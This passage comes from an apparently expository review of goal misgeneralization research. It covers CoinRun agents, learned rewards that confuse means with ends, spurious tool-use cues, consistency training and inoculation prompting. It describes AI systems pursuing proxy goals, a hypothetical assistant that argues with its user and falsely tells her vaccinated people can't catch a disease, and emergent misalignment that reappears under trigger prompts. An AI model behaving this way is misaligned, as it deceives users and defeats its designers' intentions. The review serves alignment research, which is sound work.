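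Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea, which they call *concept extrapolation*, to goals in CoinRun. Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm compared these recordings with the original training data and produced two hypotheses about the reward, which corresponded to reaching the end and getting the coin. A person looked at one high-scoring picture for each hypothesis and chose the right hypothesis. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps with the chosen hypothesis as its reward. A "prudent" version had no human help and maximised the average of the two hypotheses.

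| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over random rightward moves |
|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.5% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.1% | 3.6 points |
| Prudent agent | 65.4% | 9.9 points |
| Agent with one human choice | 71.7% | 16.2 points |

One choice between two pictures made a considerable difference, although the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The new agents also practised on levels with moved coins, which the standard agent did not, so the comparison is not quite even. The algorithm is proprietary and the paper reports only this one test, so it is hard to judge how well the method would work elsewhere. The prudent policy also depends on the goals being compatible. An agent can often get the coin and then continue to the end, but if it had to choose between a red cube and a blue ball, averaging "red" and "round" would give it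 no reason to prefer either.

Later work found that methods like DivDis depend heavily on choices their designers make. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), DivDis worked best when the two cues were unrelated in the unlabelled pictures. A rival method, D-BAT, worked best when they always conflicted. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points under other conditions. Using the second-best choice of network type and earlier training instead of the best could also lower accuracy by up to 20 points.

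Which network did better also depended on the unlabelled pictures, even when the labelled ones stayed the same. With one unlabelled set, a simple network using D-BAT scored 89% and a standard image network 57%. With another, the simple network scored 55% and the standard one 77%. Increasing the number of hypotheses from two to five brought no meaningful improvement, and with 64, the accuracy of DivDis fell.

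Diversity also seems to help less with language than with images. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, overcame spurious cues in simple image tasks by making networks learn different features. But groups of language models that Yunis trained to differ from one another predicted unfamiliar kinds of text no better than groups that differed only by chance.

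### Asking for help

An agent could also keep one goal and ask for help whenever a situation looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. The agent had trained with the coin at the end of the level. The expert was a second agent that had trained with coins in random places. At each step, the first agent could act by itself or let the expert choose the action.

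Five of the rules for when to ask for help relied on the agent's uncertainty about what to do next. All five improved its results, even when it asked rarely. But it usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom when it came to a coin in the middle, because it was not uncertain there. A program that detected unusual observations did better, especially when it used the network's internal activity instead of the raw picture. Asking at random moments worked about as well as this program and better than the five rules, probably because the agent then got some help early in the level.

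To find out what better timing could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs to decide when the agent should ask, using the test levels themselves. Both did far better than the other methods. The program given the picture asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal activity asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and it mostly asked near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all. If so, no rule based on the network's uncertainty could have detected that the coin had moved.

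Poor timing also occurs outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask in 19 environments, with changes such as harder levels and new block colours. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random was again among the strongest. In 10 environments, results improved substantially when the researchers replaced the search for an asking rule with one that could train on the test conditions.

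### Would a capable system find out for itself?

These agents were small, and a more capable system might not need such methods. A system that can do science has to recognise when two hypotheses fit the same evidence and find a test that distinguishes them. When it first sees a coin in the middle of a level, it should realise that its past rewards fit both "get the coin" and "reach the end". It could then try each, or ask someone.

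This would work if the system's goal were to do whatever its designers intended. Suppose it can achieve only one of the two outcomes, thinks the coin is the intended one with probability *p*, and gains 1 for choosing correctly. Without asking, it expects the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. If asking always reveals the answer, it is worthwhile when it costs less than

1 − max(p, 1 − p)

With *p* at 0.5, a system that aims for the goal its designers intended should accept a loss of up to 0.5 to find out which goal that is. But a system whose goal is to reach the end gets 1 by running right, whatever its designers meant, so asking would only lower its score. It could understand perfectly that the goal is ambiguous and still have no reason to ask which one they intended.

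The original training levels cannot settle which kind of system the designers have, because "do what the designers intended" fits them as well as "get the coin" and "run right" do. The data therefore also leave open whether the system has the goal of resolving the ambiguity. The CoinRun agent that ran through the wall its own critic valued most is a small example of how a system can fail to act on what it knows. It is weak evidence about more capable systems, since the critic helps with training and does not choose the actions.

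Greater capability could still help designers who use it to search for distinguishing cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* suggests that more capable systems will be better at finding or creating rare situations where an agent has high regret. The search is then part of training, so it doesn't depend on the agent seeking the answer itself, but it still depends on the reward being correct in the situations it finds.

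### What a bias still has to supply

Even with unlimited hypotheses, something has to determine which ones a program considers. Benoit and colleagues prove that a set of hypotheses can be very diverse without including a good one. For example, suppose the true rule is "round", and a learner that has seen red balls and blue cubes now has to classify two objects, a red cube and a blue ball.

| Rule | Red cube | Blue ball | Correct answers |
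|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | reward | nothing | 0 of 2 |
| "Red and round" | nothing | nothing | 1 of 2 |
| "Red or round" | reward | reward | 1 of 2 |

All three rules fit the training examples, and any two agree on at most one new object, but none does better than guessing. There are more than a million ways to label 20 new objects. Two hypotheses often suffice in practice because networks already favour some rules over others. Requiring the hypotheses to give unrelated answers is also a bias, because with equal numbers of the four kinds of object, it favours the pair "red" and "round" over any pair that includes "red and round".

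People also need to understand the hypotheses to choose between them. The person helping Armstrong and colleagues' agent could choose easily because one picture showed a coin. Many of the maze agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied relied on a single colour channel of the image. A person shown two pictures that differed only in that channel could tell very little about what the agent had learned. A bias towards features that people notice would make these choices easier.

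A good bias also greatly reduces the evidence a learner needs. Suppose objects vary in 20 ways, with two values each, and all 20 cues have agreed in training. If exactly one cue matters, five well-chosen cases can identify it, because each case can rule out about half of the remaining cues. If any rule is possible, the learner needs a label for each of the 1,048,576 kinds of object. When more evidence is available, the bias only has to keep the right rule among those the learner considers, whereas without that evidence it would have to rank the right rule first. If the reward depends on two cues together, a learner that considers only single cues could settle on a wrong rule after the same five cases.

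## Whether lessons about cues carry over to learned goals

Someone who misjudges a red cube makes one mistake, but an agent with a proxy goal can make a long series of connected mistakes, because it uses all its skills to pursue that goal. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. Booking a restaurant and arranging the meeting Alice wanted called for the same behaviour. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call. An assistant that had learned the goal of booking restaurants might argue with her, or tell her falsely that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. The absence of a pandemic was one of many conditions that never varied in training, and designers cannot list all of these in advance.

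### When an agent's actions change its situation

An agent's actions affect the situations it faces later, so its own success can create one where a proxy goal fails. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned rewards for apples and penalties when monsters caught it. Shields brought no reward, but they destroyed monsters on contact. Agents trained in 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, so collecting shields was useful. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they correctly switched to apples.

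Another agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first it chopped so badly that any improvement increased its reward. Once it became competent, it cleared the trees from most copies of its world and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Unlike people in a learning trap, this agent saw the evidence that would correct it, but only after doing the damage. The damage was permanent in a version where trees could not grow back once all of them were gone.

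### When people reward a means to an end

The rewards in these experiments were correct. In practice, designers often have to infer a reward from people's choices, which reflect what people expect to happen later as well as what they enjoy now. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. In the second case, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream, not cook vegetables more often.

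Even a slight confusion of this kind can have the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues show this with three states, which could represent ordinary life, queueing for a concert and the concert. Suppose ordinary life gives no reward, and a chance to queue comes once every 100 steps on average. Queueing gives a reward of −1 per step. From the queue, the agent can either stay or go on to the concert, which gives a reward of 100 and returns the agent to ordinary life. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives queueing +5 instead of −1.

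| Average per step | Queue, then go to the concert | Stay in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.97 | −1 |
| Learned reward | 1.03 | 5 |

The concert still has 20 times the learned reward of the queue, but the agent gets the most learned reward by queueing forever. Any learned reward above 0.99 for queueing would have the same effect.

A common way of learning rewards can produce this mistake. People compare two short sequences of events, and the algorithm assumes that they choose according to the rewards within each sequence. In Marklund and colleagues' model, people instead judge a sequence by

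r(s₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

where r is the reward in each state and V is the value of the final state, meaning the future reward a person expects from there. Because the algorithm has no term for V, it counts expected future reward as part of r. If people compare single steps, then even with unlimited data the learned reward equals V plus a constant. With longer sequences, it is a mixture of r and V.

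More comparisons of the same kind would not correct this, because the algorithm would misinterpret them too. In CoinRun, the training reward fitted both goals equally well, whereas here the learned reward favours the wrong goal. The proof that the agent gets stuck covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the best states are hard to return to and useful but unpleasant states are easy to stay in. However, they doubt that real learned rewards will fit their exact definition of the confusion.

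### How people learn and recognise goals

In *Generalizing to generalize*, Franklin and Frank (2020) tested whether people learn what to seek separately from how to move. Participants used a keyboard to reach labelled squares in a six-by-six grid, where colours showed which context they were in. Each context had one rewarded square and its own arbitrary rule for which key moved them in which direction. After training, they faced new contexts.

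| Participants | Goals and keys in training | Behaviour in new contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 129 | Each set of keys always went with the same goal | People did better if the old pairings continued than if they switched |
| 114 | Goals and keys were only weakly related | People favoured the most common goal, whichever keys they had |
| 115 | The relationship was stronger, but still ambiguous | People showed some of both patterns |

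People had therefore learned an overhypothesis about how closely goals and movements go together. They carried goals over in the second and third experiments even though they had no incentive to, since simulated learners earned more by starting afresh in each context. The effects were modest. In the second experiment, people chose the most common goal on 31% of their first attempts in a new context, compared with 25% expected by chance.

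A person who has learned "go to square A" can still pursue that goal with different keys. This ability might prevent some of the failures in CoinRun, where the agent seems to have learned only to run right. But Franklin and Frank's participants had an easier problem because they could see the possible goals. The squares also moved between trials, so no fixed position coincided with the reward the way the end wall coincided with the coin in CoinRun.

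People can also work out someone else's goal by watching them. To model this, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, collected 394 goals that people invented for a game of launching a ball among bins, conveyor belts and portals. They turned each goal into a program that scores any shot, then used the scores to estimate how likely a player with that goal would be to take it. The probability of a set of shots under a goal *g* is the product

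P(d₁ | g) · P(d₂ | g) · … · P(d_M | g)

and the method picks the goal for which this is highest. Suppose a player chooses at random among successful shots, and half the shots that reach a bin pass over a conveyor belt. Six shots over the belt would then favour "over the belt and into the bin" over "into the bin" by 64 to 1, as the size principle would. If two goals call for exactly the same shots, the method cannot separate them, because it gives every goal the same prior. The study is a proof of concept for the method and does not test how people make these inferences.

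A more direct test would give people and agents the same ambiguous goal. The object at the end of each level would have to be unfamiliar, because people already know that games reward players for collecting coins. Researchers could then move the object and see which learners followed it.

### Cues that trigger an action

The language model Gopher provided an early example of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues gave it ten worked examples that each involved requesting two unknown values before evaluating an expression. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" Its behaviour fitted the goal "ask at least one question, then answer", although its instructions were to give the answer when all the values were known. Gopher picked this up from the prompt without any change to its weights, so the example shows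 little about goals that models learn in training. InstructGPT's advice on stealing remains a doubtful example of goal misgeneralization, because one of its developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such answers.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a spurious cue in a language model's training data. They used reinforcement learning to train the model on 500 factual questions, where a web search usually helps, and 500 maths problems, where running code helps. Every factual question carried a cue, such as a label resembling an entry in a web index. After training, they added the cue to maths problems. The model searched the web on 40.1% of grade-school problems with the web-index label and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. Its accuracy hardly changed, so a test of final answers alone could have missed the fault.

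Yang and colleagues used a different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, and varied how often it appeared with search in training.

| Cued training examples that went with search | Extra searches, harder maths | Extra searches, grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
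| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The effect largely disappeared at 70% and below, but each row comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of levels helped a great deal, whereas here the effect was still clear with exceptions in 20% of cued examples. This may be because an agent that misses the coin loses its reward, while a model that searches unnecessarily can still answer correctly and lose nothing.

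The meaning of the cue also mattered. When Yang and colleagues added cues resembling computer code to factual questions, searches increased by at most 3.5 points. The model apparently responded more to cues that made sense for the tool, much as people use causal knowledge to decide which features to consider.

Yang and colleagues also suggest that a model must master a tool before a cue can trigger its use. Training with code-like cues on maths problems did not make the model run code on factual questions, and its maths accuracy barely improved during that training. This evidence is weaker, because running code may differ from searching in other ways.

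To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues had another language model judge every tool call and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one it judged unnecessary. This reduced the cue's effect to 0.3 points or less for all three search-related cues, without harming accuracy in maths. But they report results with this reward only for maths, where searching doesn't help, so the model may have learned to search only when necessary or become reluctant to search at all.

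### Ignoring a cue or judging it

Language models often change their answers because of a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without the hint. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four versions, which work on a model's words, its internal activity, its attention patterns or how often it gives the suggested answer.

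All four methods made two small models less likely to follow wrong hints, but they reduced the influence of right hints about as much. On questions the models got wrong without a hint, they followed both kinds more than half the time before training and far less afterwards. Across the four methods, the drop for right hints ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

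A model can satisfy consistency training by ignoring every hint, and 80% of the hints in this training were wrong. Gupta and colleagues changed one method's training targets to depend on whether the hint was right, but this mostly weakened the training's effect on both correct and incorrect hints. Consistency training also did not remove the mechanism that carries hints to the answer. Resetting a few attention heads to their state without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by hints.

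People can learn which cues to use in which context. The trained models' resistance to hints also depended on context, but on an irrelevant feature of it, the hint's position. They usually resisted hints placed before the answer options, as in training, much better than hints placed after them.

However, nothing in the questions marked a hint as reliable, so a model that didn't know the answer had little way to tell right hints from wrong ones. A fairer comparison with people would attribute the hints to different sources, some more reliable than others, and test whether the model learns which to trust. Training can at least avoid rewarding a model for ignoring every hint. Gupta and colleagues describe work by Wang and others in which half the hints were right and models earned rewards for correct answers. Those models still did well when the hint was right.

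### Inoculation prompting

Training examples can teach a model an unwanted trait along with a wanted one. A trait such as malice is more like a goal than a single answer is, because it can influence many kinds of behaviour. In inoculation prompting, trainers instruct the model to show the unwanted trait during training, then leave that instruction out when they use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on other topics. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but still often in capitals.

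The method can also reduce reliance on a spurious cue. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to score restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the ambiance always had high scores and the others had low ones. The test reversed this pattern. When the training instructions told the model to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance, it regained most of the accuracy lost to the spurious cue. Instructions about an unrelated concept did much worse, so in this case the trainers had to know which cue was spurious.

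In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites a report that inoculation reduced this effect by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning at Anthropic, which has begun using the method to train its Claude models.

### Is inoculation a form of blocking?

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. One could interpret this as blocking, because the instruction already predicts Spanish and leaves little prediction error to connect Spanish with ordinary requests. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.02 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. If the size of an update is proportional to 1 minus this probability, the instruction reduces the first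 update by about nine-tenths.

One of Tan and colleagues' experiments has the two phases of a blocking experiment. They first trained a model to answer in Spanish when its instructions included "You are Bob" and in capitals when they included "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to these examples limited how much the model learned to answer in Spanish, about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

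Wichers and colleagues also found that instructions usually worked better if they produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. Blocking would predict this, but it can't explain a fifth case, in which none of the instructions produced the behaviour beforehand and they still inoculated the model. A cue must already predict an outcome to block learning about another cue.

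*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* offers an explanation that applies here. The model may quickly learn during training to link the unwanted trait to the instruction, so it has less need to learn the trait in general. That would make inoculation more like overshadowing or gradient starvation, where the model learns one cue faster than the other even though it had learned neither beforehand.

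In the same analysis, irrelevant prompts, such as one describing the model as a chess player, sometimes suppressed a trait too. Overshadowing could explain this, because training can lead the model to attribute the outcome partly to any prompt that appears in every example. However, in a version of the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts strengthened both habits, which neither blocking nor overshadowing predicts.

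Inoculated behaviour can also return. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), one measure of misalignment rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine, as the training prompts had, and to 0.38 when it mentioned a sandbox. This is compatible with blocking, because the cue learned first keeps its strength and similar cues should share some of it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found something like a generalization gradient, in that prompts brought back more of the behaviour when they put the model's internal activity closer to its state under the training instruction. But similarity inside the network differs from similarity of meaning, since *Conditional misalignment* reports that even prompts with the opposite meaning can trigger the behaviour.

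Contrasting examples may make the trigger narrower. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, point out that adding the instruction to every example can weaken the wanted trait and let unrelated prompts bring back the unwanted one. Giving some examples an ordinary prompt instead reduced both problems on average across six setups, although one or the other got worse in two of them. Similarly, Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons responded mainly to the trained pitch after training that included periods of silence.
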